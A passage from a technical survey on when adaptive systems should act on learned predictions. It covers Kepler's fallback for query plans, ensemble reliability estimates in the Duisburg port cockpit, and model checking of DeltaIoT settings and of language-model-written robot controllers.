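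To test Kepler on unfamiliar queries, Doshi and colleagues removed part of the training data for one Stack template. They left out certain sites in one version and the latest 20% of dates in the other. They counted a regression whenever a query ran at least 10% slower than with the default plan. The table converts their speedups into total running times, scaled so that PostgreSQL's default plans take 100 seconds.

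| | Unfamiliar sites | Unfamiliar dates |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate every time | 95.8 s | 49.3 s |
| Kepler without fallback | 128.0 s | 53.6 s |
| Kepler with fallback | 100.3 s | 54.9 s |
| Regressions without fallback | 23.8% | 3.3% |
| Regressions with fallback | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On the unfamiliar sites, the fallback prevented a large loss but missed a possible saving of about 4%. On the unfamiliar dates, it increased the total time by 2.4% but removed nearly all the regressions. Both trade-offs are worthwhile, though the results come from a single query template.

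Kepler used SNGP in both versions, so the table shows the effect of the fallback, not of SNGP. Doshi and colleagues compared SNGP with an ordinary network only on queries like those in training. On these, SNGP caused fewer regressions on every template tested, with similar or better speedups. They did not test an ordinary network with a fallback on the unfamiliar queries, where SNGP should help most.

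New plans can also do serious harm even when the regression rate is low. Suppose a thousand queries take one second each. If new plans halve the time of 998 queries and make the other two take 300 seconds each, the regression rate is only 0.2%, but the total running time rises from 1,000 to 1,099 seconds. Kepler's network does not predict running times, so the fallback rule cannot distinguish a plan that might be slightly slower from one that might be disastrously slower.

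Training gives extra weight to examples in which a plan was slower than the default. This takes some account of harm, but it makes the confidence hard to read as a probability. If such examples count three times and all others once, a plan that is near-optimal in 90% of similar cases and slower than the default in the rest should get a confidence of 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. Doshi and colleagues call the confidence calibrated, but they show only that regressions and speedups both fall smoothly as the threshold rises, which is evidence of discrimination rather than calibration. An operator can still choose a threshold by testing several, though Doshi and colleagues used 0.9 throughout without tuning it.

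Kepler also takes a lot of processor time to train. The test runs used an average of 39 days per template. A one-second query that became 2.41 times as fast would have to run nearly six million times to save that much time.

### Slow plans in an outside test

Xiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PAR2QO*, tested Kepler on a film database with 33 query templates. Kepler was 1.94 times as fast as PostgreSQL on queries that imitated past use, but only 1.07 times as fast on queries designed to cover a wide range of row counts. In the second test, it sped up 19 templates by at least a fifth, more templates than any other method. However, four templates took more than twice as long as with PostgreSQL, and the worst took about five times as long.

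Kepler did worse when the mix of queries changed. After training on the imitated past queries, it took 1.65 times as long as PostgreSQL on a mix of every kind of query in the study. Falling back to PostgreSQL's plan cannot cause such a slowdown, so Kepler must have used bad plans of its own, either because its confidence was too high or because the threshold in this test was too low. The test put Kepler at a disadvantage by using only 50 training queries per template, while Doshi and colleagues had used at least 200.

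Xiu and colleagues also changed the data in the tables, for example by training on one category of title and testing on others. Kepler was then up to six times slower than PostgreSQL. SNGP offers little protection here because the network's only inputs are the values in the query. If the ticket shop's customer table grows a hundredfold, the network still assigns the same high confidence to a query for a familiar event. Kepler's designers assume that the data change slowly enough for periodic retraining to keep up.

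### When the default plan is bad

Regressions are counted against the default plan, so falling back to that plan never counts as one, even when it is slow. For one Stack template, PostgreSQL's plans took 8.6 seconds on average and the best candidates took 1.1, so a fallback could waste more than seven seconds. Bad row estimates often cause slow default plans. On a sample of queries from another template, PostgreSQL estimated a single row for 64% of the joins (steps that combine tables), and many of them produced far more.

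Xiu and colleagues found that a fallback can remove most of a method's speedup. One simple method, which picked the stored plan with the lowest estimated cost, ran 1.56 times as fast as PostgreSQL on the queries with a wide range of row counts. When they added a check that sent doubtful cases back to the optimizer, the speedup fell to 1.04 times. The check and the optimizer relied on the same faulty row estimates.

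Their own system, PAR2QO, has no such fallback. It learns how wrong the row estimates tend to be and picks the plan with the lowest expected penalty, which is the extra time a plan takes compared with the best one. Suppose the estimate is right with probability 0.8. Plan A takes 1 second if it is right and 20 if it is wrong, while plan B takes 2 seconds either way. Plan A is probably faster, but its expected penalty is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for plan B, so PAR2QO would choose B. On the mixture of queries, it was 1.35 to 1.75 times as fast as PostgreSQL, depending on the training queries, although a few query templates still ran slower.

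Other recent systems check plans by running them. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) presents LimeQO, which tries new plans offline and adopts only those that beat the default. This prevents regressions as long as the data stay similar, but it suits only queries that recur. *LQRS* (2025) postpones some choices until the query is running and real row counts are available. On four benchmarks it was faster than the other learned methods tested, and it caused fewer regressions than Lero, an earlier learned optimizer.

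*Towards Industrial-Scale Parametric Query Optimization* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned optimizer reached speeds up to 1.62 times those of the standard optimizer in OceanBase, a large-scale database. But regressions still hinder commercial adoption of learned optimizers, according to *RELOAD* (2026). The code repository for Google's *Kepler* has been read-only since October 2024, with a notice that it is not an officially supported product. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026) notes that some commercial databases limit regressions more simply, by storing earlier plans and going back to them when a new one turns out slower.

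## Duisburg port and the displayed probability of a delay

Azure's scheduler and Kepler both apply their thresholds without human approval. *Data-driven Deep Learning for Proactive Terminal Process Management* (Metzger, Franke and Jansen, 2019) describes a prototype screen, the "terminal productivity cockpit", that researchers built at the port of Duisburg in western Germany. The screen shows an operator the probability that a freight train will leave late, and the operator decides what to do.

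Duisburg is the world's largest inland container port, and the dense city around it leaves no room to expand. The cockpit covers one terminal, logport III, where two gantry cranes move containers between trucks and trains. Each train has a fixed slot on the public rail network. If it misses the slot, someone has to reschedule it, and the port may face penalties for late deliveries. The adaptation is a change to the work plan, such as moving workers to a train that is running late, and the fallback is to keep the plan. The cockpit supplies only the prediction, and the operator chooses the change.

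### What the screen shows

For each train in the terminal, the operator sees:

- the loading status of every container, with arrows for unloading and loading, green for a container that is on the train and red for a possible problem
- the planned departure time
- the time left until then
- the predicted departure time
- an alarm if the cockpit predicts a delay
- a reliability estimate, which is a percentage intended as the probability that the alarm is correct.

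Metzger and colleagues compare the reliability estimate to the chance of rain in a weather forecast. The estimate is a forecast claim, as defined in the opening section. The screen does not show how long a change to the work plan would take or how often such changes succeed, so the operator has to know both.

### How the networks produce the percentage

The cranes transmit data on about 100 variables every five seconds, including their position, speed, load and faults. Recurrent neural networks use these data to make predictions. They process a sequence one event at a time and retain information from earlier events, so a single network can make a prediction at any checkpoint during loading. With simpler types of network, each checkpoint may need its own network.

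The cockpit uses an ensemble of *m* recurrent networks. They differ because bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) trains each one on its own random sample of the records. The training program draws records with replacement until the sample is 60% as large as the full set, so some records appear several times and others not at all. The ensemble was 8.4% more accurate than a single network, but Metzger and colleagues used it mainly to obtain the reliability estimate.

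Each network *i* predicts a departure time *T*ᵢ. If *k* of the *m* networks predict a departure later than planned, the cockpit computes:

predicted departure = (*T*₁ + … + *T*ₘ)/*m*

alarm if *k* ≥ *m*/2

reliability estimate = *k*/*m*.

Here is how this would work for two trains due to leave at 20:30, with only five networks:

| | Five predictions | Predicted departure | Networks predicting a delay | Alarm |
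|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train A | 20:20, 20:35, 20:40, 21:00, 21:15 | 20:46 | 4 of 5 | Yes, 80% |
| Train B | 20:25, 20:26, 20:28, 21:10, 21:21 | 20:46 | 2 of 5 | No |

Both trains have a predicted departure 16 minutes after the planned one, but only train A gets an alarm. Two of the networks predict a long delay for train B, which raises the mean but not the number of votes. An operator who saw a late predicted departure without an alarm might well be puzzled.

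### Whether a vote share is a probability

The vote share estimates how often a network trained on another random sample of the same records would predict a delay. That frequency can be far from the probability that the train will be late.

Suppose that, given everything the cranes record, the departure time of a train due to leave at 20:30 is normally distributed with an average of 20:35 and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The probability of a delay is then 60%. Each network estimates the average departure time. If their estimates scatter around 20:35 with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 69% of them will be later than 20:30. With much more training data, the scatter might shrink to two minutes, and 99% of the networks would predict a delay. The operator would see the reliability rise from 69% to 99%, although the probability of a delay was still 60%.

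This is because disagreement between the networks reflects missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), not the inherent randomness of loading a train. To address this, each network could predict a probability of delay, and the cockpit could average these probabilities.

The networks can also be wrong together. With samples of 60%, each network trains on about 45% of the distinct records, but all the records come from the same past. If the terminal introduces a new customs check, none of the networks will have trained on data that includes it. The networks also use the same sensors, and the project had to cope with missing data and device clocks that disagreed. A clock that ran ten minutes fast could bias every network's prediction in the same direction, and their agreement would look like high reliability.

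Adding networks to an ensemble does little to reduce the errors they share. If each network's error has a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the errors are independent, the error of the average of 100 networks has a standard deviation of about two minutes. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation is about 14 minutes. Relatedly, Inoue (2019) found in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* that ensembles do not help with inputs for which a network gives a high probability to a wrong answer.

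A vote share that ranks alarms well can still be useful, because the port could then correct it with a calibration check. Metzger and colleagues do not report such a check. It would be easiest to do before operators start using the cockpit, because a train that leaves on time after an operator has sent extra workers looks like a false alarm in the records.

### A 69% alarm with 3 hours 12 minutes left

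In one example in the paper, a train is due to leave at 20:30. The cockpit predicts a departure at 21:08, gives the alarm a reliability of 69% and shows that 3 hours and 12 minutes remain. Rescheduling workers takes around three hours. Metzger and colleagues suggest that the operator may decide not to act, because the probability is relatively low and there is little time.

Whether 69% is low depends on the costs. The paper gives none for this train, so this example uses the ticket shop's figures from the opening section, 300 euros for the adaptation and 1,000 euros for the loss it might prevent. It also assumes that 69% is a calibrated probability. If rescheduling prevents the delay 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.375 and the operator should reschedule, because the expected loss is 438 euros with the change and 690 euros without it. If a late start reduces the success rate to 40%, the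 threshold rises to 0.75 and the operator should keep the plan, because rescheduling would raise the expected loss to 714 euros.

The success rate of rescheduling depends on the time left before the planned departure. Suppose rescheduling takes three hours on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and works 80% of the time if the workers arrive before the departure but is useless otherwise.

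| Time left | Workers arrive in time | Change prevents the delay | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 98% | 78% | 0.38 |
| 3 h 30 min | 84% | 67% | 0.45 |
| 3 h 12 min | 66% | 52% | 0.57 |
| 3 h | 50% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 2 h 45 min | 31% | 25% | None |

On these assumptions, the operator should act on the 69% alarm immediately, because in about nine minutes it will no longer justify the cost. With 2 hours 45 minutes left, even a 100% probability of delay would not justify the cost.

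The alarm rule is a poor match for these costs. With four hours left, the operator should act on any probability above 0.38, but the cockpit raises an alarm only when at least half the networks predict a delay. Every alarm would therefore be worth acting on, whatever its percentage. Extra workers would also be worthwhile for a train with a 45% chance of delay, but the cockpit would raise no alarm for it.

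### Acting early or waiting for a better prediction

Predictions usually become more accurate as loading proceeds, because the networks have more information. But a late prediction leaves fewer options and less time to try something else if the first change fails. For example, once a container is on board a ship, the shipper can no longer send it by train instead.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much time is left. Suppose that in 12 minutes a report from the crane will move the forecast from 69% to either 95% or 10%. With four hours left, acting now has an expected loss of 451 euros, while waiting for the report and then choosing has an expected loss of 400. With 3 hours 12 minutes left, the expected loss is 628 euros for acting now and 634 for waiting. The report is equally informative in both cases, but in the second the change is much less likely to work by the time the report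 arrives.

Researchers have measured earliness in two ways. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017), a review and benchmark, tests accuracy after each event. It also describes the other way, which is to wait until a prediction is confident enough and record how many events that took. This is closer to what an operator does.

A simple policy is to act as soon as a prediction's reliability exceeds a threshold. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) accounts for the different effects of early and late alarms, and its experiments showed that waiting a little after that point can give better results at lower cost. EARLIEST, a model by Hartvigsen, Sen and colleagues, instead learns both how to classify a series of measurements and when to stop waiting for more. *A Proactive Self-Adaptation Approach Based on Ensemble Prediction for Service-Based Systems* (2024) addresses the same trade-off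 between acting early and waiting in software that combines services from several providers.

### What the cost experiments measured

Metzger and colleagues assess the value of reliability estimates in three experiments that use Cargo 2000, a public dataset from an international freight forwarder, rather than data from the port. The dataset covers 3,942 shipments over five months. In the first two experiments, every prediction was made at one fixed point, about halfway through the shipment.

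The first experiment tested a threshold on the vote share, and the average saving was 14%. The experimenters varied two quantities: the cost of a change as a fraction *λ* of the penalty for a delay, and the probability *α* that a shipment arrives on time after a change. A needless change could therefore cause a delay, with probability 1 − *α*. If *p* is the probability of a delay without any change, acting pays when

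*p* > *λ* + (1 − *α*).

When *λ* is at least as large as *α*, the right-hand side is at least 1 and acting never saves money. This was true of 47.5% of the combinations. In most of the others, a threshold on the vote share reduced costs further, by 2% to 54%. The 14% average covers only the combinations in which the threshold helped, and it uses the best threshold for each, chosen with knowledge of the results. A company that had to set its threshold in advance would probably save less.

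The experiment also suggests that the weakest alarms were right less often than their vote shares implied, at least for these shipments and the simpler networks used to predict them. If changes work 60% of the time, a change prevents more delays than it causes when the probability of a delay is above 40%. Every alarm had at least half the votes, so if vote shares were accurate probabilities, acting on every alarm would have led to the fewest delays. But when changes worked less than 70% of the time, ignoring the weakest alarms could reduce delays.

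The second experiment added the size of the delay. It multiplied the vote share by the penalty for the predicted delay and triggered a change when the product exceeded a limit. A 60% chance of a 1,000-euro penalty then counts for more than a 90% chance of a 200-euro one (600 against 180). This saved a further 14.8% on average compared with the first method. The gain came from penalties that grow with the length of the delay. When the penalty was the same for every delay, the new method did worse than the first. The Duisburg screen shows the predicted departure next to the reliability, so an operator who knew the penalties could make a similar calculation.

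In the third experiment, the software made predictions at many checkpoints and acted on the first prediction that was reliable enough. This cost 9.2% less on average than always using the same checkpoint. The three percentages cannot be added because each experiment used a different baseline.

All three also depend on assumed success rates. The freight records show how each shipment went, but not what would have happened if someone had changed the plan. The port would need to find out how often such changes work for its own trains before it could expect similar savings.

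### Learning the threshold during operation

A company usually fits its threshold to the costs and conditions in past cases, so the threshold can become outdated when penalties rise or the terminal changes its working hours. In *Triggering Proactive Business Process Adaptations via Online Reinforcement Learning*, Metzger, Kley and Palm (2020) let the software learn when to act while the process runs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the positive or negative rewards that follow. At each step, their program receives a new prediction and its reliability, and chooses whether to trigger a change or wait.

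On average, this cost 12.2% less than a threshold fitted beforehand. Metzger and colleagues used three public datasets, one on traffic fines and two on loan applications, so the result is weak evidence about ports. It also can't be compared directly with the savings on air freight.

Learning during operation has drawbacks too. A program that starts without a good policy has to make mistakes on real cases, and a terminal with a few dozen trains a week would provide feedback slowly. The feedback is also ambiguous, since a train that leaves on time after a change might have done so anyway.

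Many methods now exist for timing a change, but earlier studies tested them with different baselines and datasets, and some of the datasets were confidential. *Automatically Reconciling the Trade-off between Prediction Accuracy and Earliness* (Metzger, Kley and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the main methods on four public datasets with two types of prediction model. The best method depends on the circumstances, and the paper gives only initial recommendations for choosing one.

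### What the operator said

The researchers demonstrated the cockpit to logport III's terminal operator and held structured interviews. Feedback was very positive overall. In the first rounds, however, the operator felt overwhelmed by the amount of information on the screen and asked to see only what could indicate a problem and its cause. The researchers then removed much of the information and made the alarms more prominent.

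This is useful evidence about the design of the screen, but not about whether the percentage helps operators. Metzger and colleagues conclude that reliability estimates help operators decide whether to act, but they did not compare decisions made with and without them. The interviews do not show whether an operator would treat 69% differently from 89%, or would understand that an alarm can never show less than 50%. Answering these questions would take a controlled comparison of displays, of the kind researchers have since run with pilots.

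The paper estimates that the cockpit could raise the number of trains leaving on time by up to 4.7%, based on historical data rather than a trial in which operators used it. *Ensemble Deep Learning for Proactive Terminal Process Management* (Metzger, Franke and Jansen, 2021) repeats the 4.7% and adds estimated cost savings of up to 22.5%. Both figures depend on how often operators would act on an alarm and how often acting would help, and nobody had measured either.

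### Several late trains and one spare crew

The calculations so far treat each train separately, but a terminal may have three alarms and only one crew available. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Uncertainty and Resource Constraints*, Shoush (2025) points out that most earlier methods ignored both this limit and the uncertainty of their predictions. Prescriptive process monitoring software recommends when to intervene in a running business process. Shoush's main example is a bank that can send a hesitant loan applicant a second offer if an employee has time to prepare one.

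Shoush combines three kinds of model. A predictive model estimates the probability of a bad outcome, a causal model estimates how much an intervention would improve the outcome, and a survival model estimates how urgent the case is. In one version, users write rules that first filter the cases and then rank those that remain. In another, reinforcement learning finds the policy. At the port, such a system might send the crew to a train with a 60% chance of delay because extra workers could help it leave on time, rather than to a train with a 95% chance of delay because its crane is broken.

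In tests on real records, including loan applications, adding measures of uncertainty improved the choice of interventions, most of all when resources were limited. This makes sense, because with few crews, sending one to the wrong train can leave none for the train that needs it.

Shoush also applies conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to produce a set or range of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, proposes plotting such ranges for factory operators. If the method also estimates how variable current conditions are, a sudden widening of the range, or "uncertainty spike", can warn operators of unfamiliar or noisy conditions while the product still meets its target. At Duisburg, a range such as 20:25 to 21:50 would give the operator more information than a mean departure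 time and a vote share. But the chosen frequency holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. Burger also illustrates the charts with simulated data, so their effect on operators' decisions remains untested.

*SimBank* (2025) and *ProCause* (2025) also address the missing evidence about interventions. *SimBank* simulates cases so that researchers can run the same case with and without an intervention. *ProCause* generates the outcomes that would have followed from a different choice, so that researchers can evaluate a policy on cases where nobody tried it. Both depend on how well the simulation or the generated outcomes match reality. A terminal could get more direct evidence by choosing at random which of its borderline alarms to act on. Shoush lists randomised trials among the next steps for the field.

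## Model checking of proposals for sensor networks and robots

At Duisburg, the operator sees how likely a delay is but has to guess whether a change of plan would prevent it. Some systems can calculate the effect of an adaptation in advance because engineers have written a mathematical model of their behavior. A program called a probabilistic model checker takes this model, with the proposal built in, and computes the probability that the system will meet a stated requirement. The downstream logic can then accept or reject the proposal without the proposer having to report its confidence.

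### Exact and statistical checking

The simplest kind of model is a Markov chain, which lists the possible states of a system and the probability of moving from each state to every other. Suppose a battery-powered sensor sends a packet of data to a relay, which passes it on to a gateway. Each attempt takes one time slot and succeeds 90% of the time, and after a failure the device tries again. The requirement is that a packet reaches the gateway within three slots with a probability of at least 0.95. The checker works out where the packet may be after each slot:

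| | At the sensor | At the relay | At the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| After slot 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
| After slot 2 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.810 |
| After slot 3 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 |

The result, 0.972, meets the requirement. Suppose a proposer suggests a lower transmission power to save energy, and each attempt then succeeds only 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.896, so the system should reject the proposal.

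Many models also contain choices, such as which way a robot turns. These models are Markov decision processes, and the checker computes the probability under the best or worst choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes uses ranging from the Bluetooth protocol to mobile robots in offices and care homes. The robots' control software repeatedly ran the checker as the map changed.

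Exact checking has to cover every state the system can reach, and the number of states grows quickly. Twenty sensors with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Statistical model checking avoids this by simulating the model many times and counting how often the requirement holds. Agha and Palmskog (2018) give the example of a communication system that must keep the probability of more than five messages in a queue below 0.01. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say the method works particularly well when the model contains no choices and the requirement covers a limited period. Some tools, such as PRISM, offer both exact and statistical checking.

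A statistical checker returns an interval and a confidence level, for example 7% packet loss, give or take one percentage point, with 90% confidence. It needs about 6,800 runs for that precision if the true probability is near 0.5, but only about 1,300 if it is near 0.05. *UPPAAL*, the checker used with the sensor network described below, can determine when to stop as the results come in, according to its *Confidence Intervals* page. Budde and colleagues (2025) report that statistical checkers can easily beat exact ones in competitions that allow approximate answers. But they found that many tools give wrong results more often than their stated confidence implies.

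The confidence level applies to each check separately. If a system checks 25 settings with 90% confidence each, the chance that all 25 intervals contain their true values may be as low as 7%. The best estimate is more likely than the others to be too good.

### DeltaIoT and its learned filter

DeltaIoT is a network of battery-powered sensors on the KU Leuven campus in Belgium that researchers use to test self-adaptive systems. The sensors relay data through one another to a gateway. Interference and traffic vary, so the managing system can change the network's settings in each cycle, which lasts several minutes. It can adjust each sensor's transmission power and, for sensors with two outgoing links, the share of messages sent over each link. The aim is to limit packet loss and delay while using little energy.

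Three sensors have two links each, and each sensor can divide its messages between its links in six ways, which gives 6³ = 216 possible settings. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) also describes a larger version with 4,096 settings. Checking all of them can take longer than the time available for a decision.

Quin, Weyns and Gheibi (2023), in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning*, therefore put a learned filter in front of the checker. For the version with 216 settings, it works as follows:

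1. A classifier predicts which settings will keep packet loss below 10% and latency below 5%.
2. A second model predicts the energy use of those settings, and the filter keeps the 25 with the lowest predictions (or 10, in a stricter version).
3. The statistical checker examines these settings and a few others chosen at random, which give the filter fresh training data.
4. The system adopts the setting with the lowest estimated energy use among those that meet both limits.

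The table compares three versions of the filter with a system that checks all 216 settings.

| Filter | Settings discarded | Extra packet loss (percentage points) | Extra energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits only | 56.5% | 0.05 | Not a goal |
| At most 25 settings | 88.5% | 0.09 | 0.06% |
| At most 10 settings | 95.4% | 0.52 | 0.15% |

The strictest filter cut checking time by 96% and hardly changed the averages. But in seven cycles the network missed a limit it would have met if the checker had examined every setting. Averages can hide such failures, so an engineer who has to guarantee the limits should choose the filter by the number of cycles in which the network misses a limit.

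The checker will probably reject a bad setting that the filter keeps, and this takes only a little time. But if the filter discards the only good setting, no later step can recover it. The filter therefore doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it should rarely discard a good setting.

Choosing settings at random is a useful comparison because a checker can make even a poor filter look good. In one such test, random selection missed the limits in 28 of 300 cycles, and the learned filter missed them in 12. *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2023) reports a weaker result for learning, in simulated drones that protect crops from birds. A neural network predicted how long each drone would wait for a charger. It seemed helpful compared with assuming no wait or a wait of 100 time steps, but assuming a constant 35 steps worked about as well.

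### A bound on the filter's effect

Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, derive a limit on how much a filter can worsen the result. They consider a system that tries to minimise packet loss. A linear regression predicts the loss for every setting, the filter keeps settings with a prediction below a cutoff *C*, and a statistical checker examines those. Without the filter, the error in the best setting's estimated loss is at most *κ* with probability 1 − *α*. With the filter, the bound becomes

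error ≤ *R* + *κ*, where *R* = √(*r* + *δ*),

with a probability of at least

(1 − *η*)(1 − *α*)²[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

Here, *r* is the regression's mean squared error on its training data. The term *δ* allows for larger errors on new data, and *η* is the chance that this allowance is too small. There are *n* settings whose true loss is within *R* of the best, and the filter keeps each of them with probability at least *p*.

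The idea behind the bound is that losing the best setting does little harm if the filter keeps another that is nearly as good. Suppose each prediction is equally likely to fall anywhere within *R* of the true value. If *B* is the lowest predicted loss, then

*p* = (*C* − *B*)/(2*R*).

In the paper's example, *R* is 5 percentage points, the lowest prediction is 7%, the cutoff is 10% and 25 settings are nearly as good as the best. This gives *p* = 0.3, and the filter almost certainly keeps at least one of them. With a cutoff of 8%, *p* falls to 0.1 and the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. (The paper prints 0.96, which does not match its formula.)

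That calculation treats the 25 prediction errors as independent, which is doubtful when one regression makes all the predictions. Many settings send data over the same links, so if the regression overestimates the loss on one link, it may push all the good settings above the cutoff together. In the extreme case where all 25 share one error, the chance of keeping a good setting could be as low as 0.1.

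The bound also assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same conditions as later cases. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a network where interference persists from one cycle to the next and changes over the seasons.

Gheibi and colleagues tested the bound on 200 cycles of DeltaIoT with 4,096 settings. The error from filtering ranged from 0 to 10.4 percentage points, with a mean of 2.1, and stayed within the bound. But the bound is too loose to help an engineer choose a filter, and the measured errors are a better guide as long as conditions stay similar. The regression had 85 inputs, and *κ* was one percentage point. If each of the 4,096 settings in the 30 training cycles counts as an independent example and *η* is 0.1, the formula gives a bound of at least 32 percentage points, even for a regression that fits its training data perfectly. More data could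 not reduce the bound below about 15 points, because part of *δ* comes from the checker's error. With *α* also at 0.1, as in the test, the guaranteed probability is at most 0.73.

### When the quality of every setting changes

Conditions can change. Construction work near a few sensors, for instance, can add noise to their links and change the packet loss of every setting that uses them. Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, call this drift of the adaptation space (the set of available settings with their estimated qualities). Such drift can affect most of the settings at once, whereas Kepler's safeguard concerns a single unfamiliar query.

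They simulated DeltaIoT with 16 sensors and 1,296 settings for 350 cycles. In this version, people define the goals by marking and ranking regions on a chart of packet loss against energy use. In each cycle, the system checks settings in random order until it finds one whose result lies in the best available region. If more than ten results fall outside all the regions, it stops looking for a good fit.

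From about cycle 250, most results lay outside the known regions. Mean packet loss rose from 10% to 38%, while a system with a complete and correct ranking would have lost 17.7%. A version with an earlier form of Quin and colleagues' filter still lost 37.3%. The checker still worked, since it used current measurements of noise and traffic, but the system chose badly because nobody had ranked the new regions.

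The proposed remedy is a second learning layer that watches the first:

1. Every ten cycles, the layer collects the latest check results and counts those outside all known regions.
2. If they make up at least 20% of the results, it fits up to five new regions to them.
3. It shows the regions to an operator, who can redraw them and then ranks the old and new ones together.
4. The system uses the new ranking from then on.

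With this layer, packet loss after the change was 18.0%, almost as low as with the ideal ranking. When the layer detected the new regions but no operator ranked them, packet loss was 38.0%, so detection alone did not reduce it. Software can discover a new trade-off between packet loss and energy, but someone has to decide whether it is a good one. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines both goals, the average over all scenarios was 0.79 with the operator's ranking and 0.68 without it.

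These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the "operator" was a program that applied fixed preferences. A real operator might be away or might misread the chart. Gheibi and Weyns also tried six orders in which new regions could appear. In three of them, the layer brought no significant gain on the combined scale because the existing system performed well enough. An earlier version, described in *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (2022), dealt with changes in the learner's inputs, such as intermittent noise from machinery. On DeltaIoT it could retrain without an operator, because people's preferences among the outcomes had not changed.

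### Controllers written by a language model

In DeltaIoT, the proposer picks from a fixed list of settings. Arya and colleagues apply model checking to controllers written by a language model, which are less restricted. Their main test represents a robot that works in buildings with different maps. The robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding an obstacle that moves back and forth. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15.

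A controller is a list of rules, and the robot follows the first rule that allows a move. One rule, for example, allows any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal without any risk of slipping into the obstacle's path. Because the rules refer to features such as "closer" and "risky" rather than particular squares, the same list can work on many maps. The researchers wrote these features by hand.

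Before each run, the system looks for a controller that meets every requirement on the new map. It first checks the current controller, then any others in its library, and asks the language model for a new one only if all of those fail. The robot must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8, visit the goals in the right order with at least the same probability, and avoid the obstacle on each leg with a probability of at least 0.7.

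PRISM computes these probabilities by repeated approximation, and an approximation that stops too early could be too high. The system therefore obtains a lower and an upper bound for each probability and uses the less favourable one. If the required probability is at least 0.8 and the bounds are 0.799 and 0.801, the system would not accept the controller unless a more precise calculation raised the lower bound to at least 0.8.

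In the example from the opening section, the controller rejected at 0.793 failed the requirement to reach the second goal before the third. No stored controller passed, so the language model wrote a new one for this map and three earlier training maps. The new controller scored 0.822 on that requirement, met the others, and was added to the library.

The rejected controller would have fallen short in only about seven more runs per thousand than the requirement allows. The rule ignores the consequences of rejecting a controller, so it suits requirements set as firm limits. If a robot had an urgent delivery and no other controller, running at 0.793 might well be better than not running at all.

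The language model rarely gets everything right the first time. When a controller fails, PRISM's results show where runs go wrong and which rule is responsible. One early attempt had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the first leg. The feedback pointed to a rule that allowed a downward move from which the robot could slip into the obstacle, and the language model then excluded risky moves from that rule. Finally, a search program tries small edits, such as removing a rule or swapping two.

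The table gives the share of unseen maps on which a controller met every requirement. The language model was Claude Haiku 5.5. The training maps were at most 11 squares wide, and the test maps were up to 20.

| Controller | Random maps | Maps with a common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with feedback and repair | 91% | 89% |
| Language model, first answer only | 76% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% |
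| Decision trees with the same features | 58% | 60% |

The full method passed on about 90% of the maps, compared with at most 77% for the learned alternatives. Two other language models passed on between 68% and 94%. Feedback seems to have been worthwhile, because asking the language model to start over just as often passed on only 77% of the random maps and 75% of the patterned ones.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) has a language model write the weights of a neural network directly, again using a model checker to guide the repairs. Rules have the advantage over weights that an engineer can read them.

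### The cost of checking and what happens when nothing passes

Checking a stored controller took a median of 2.7 seconds. Computing a controller from scratch for a single grid map took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored one. Having the language model write a new controller took about 13 minutes, longer than computing one directly, so it saves time only if the system reuses the controller. The time saved made up for the writing time after about nine maps on 10 × 10 grids and after three on 14 × 14 grids.

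Controllers reused from the library served about 95% of runs in sequences on randomly chosen maps, and about 85% in three sequences that the researchers put together by hand. Adding newly written controllers raised the second figure to at least 94%.

When no controller passed on a grid map, the system could only postpone the run. It could not use PRISM to compute a controller for that map, because in practice PRISM exports a computed controller only when there is a single requirement. Each postponed map had a controller that would have met the requirements, but the language model had failed to find it.

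Versions of the computer game Pac-Man were harder. Controllers had to keep the probability of the ghosts catching Pac-Man at or below 0.56, and none passed in games of more than 20 moves. The system postponed 13 of 36 games, although PRISM could have computed a controller for each of them. In games of 50 moves, even a perfect player's probability of being caught would have been less than 0.01 below the limit.

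Postponing an adaptation is safe for a robot that can wait at its charging station. It is less helpful when the system is already failing, as in an overloaded data centre, because doing nothing then causes harm too. Such a system needs a fallback whose effects engineers have checked in advance.

### What the guarantee covers

A model checker replaces reliance on the language model's confidence with a check of the proposed rules. Because PRISM examines the rules themselves, its check is just as strict when the language model is badly overconfident. Like Kepler's confidence, the check concerns the result of the adaptation. If PRISM also checks the current settings, the system can determine whether a change would be an improvement.

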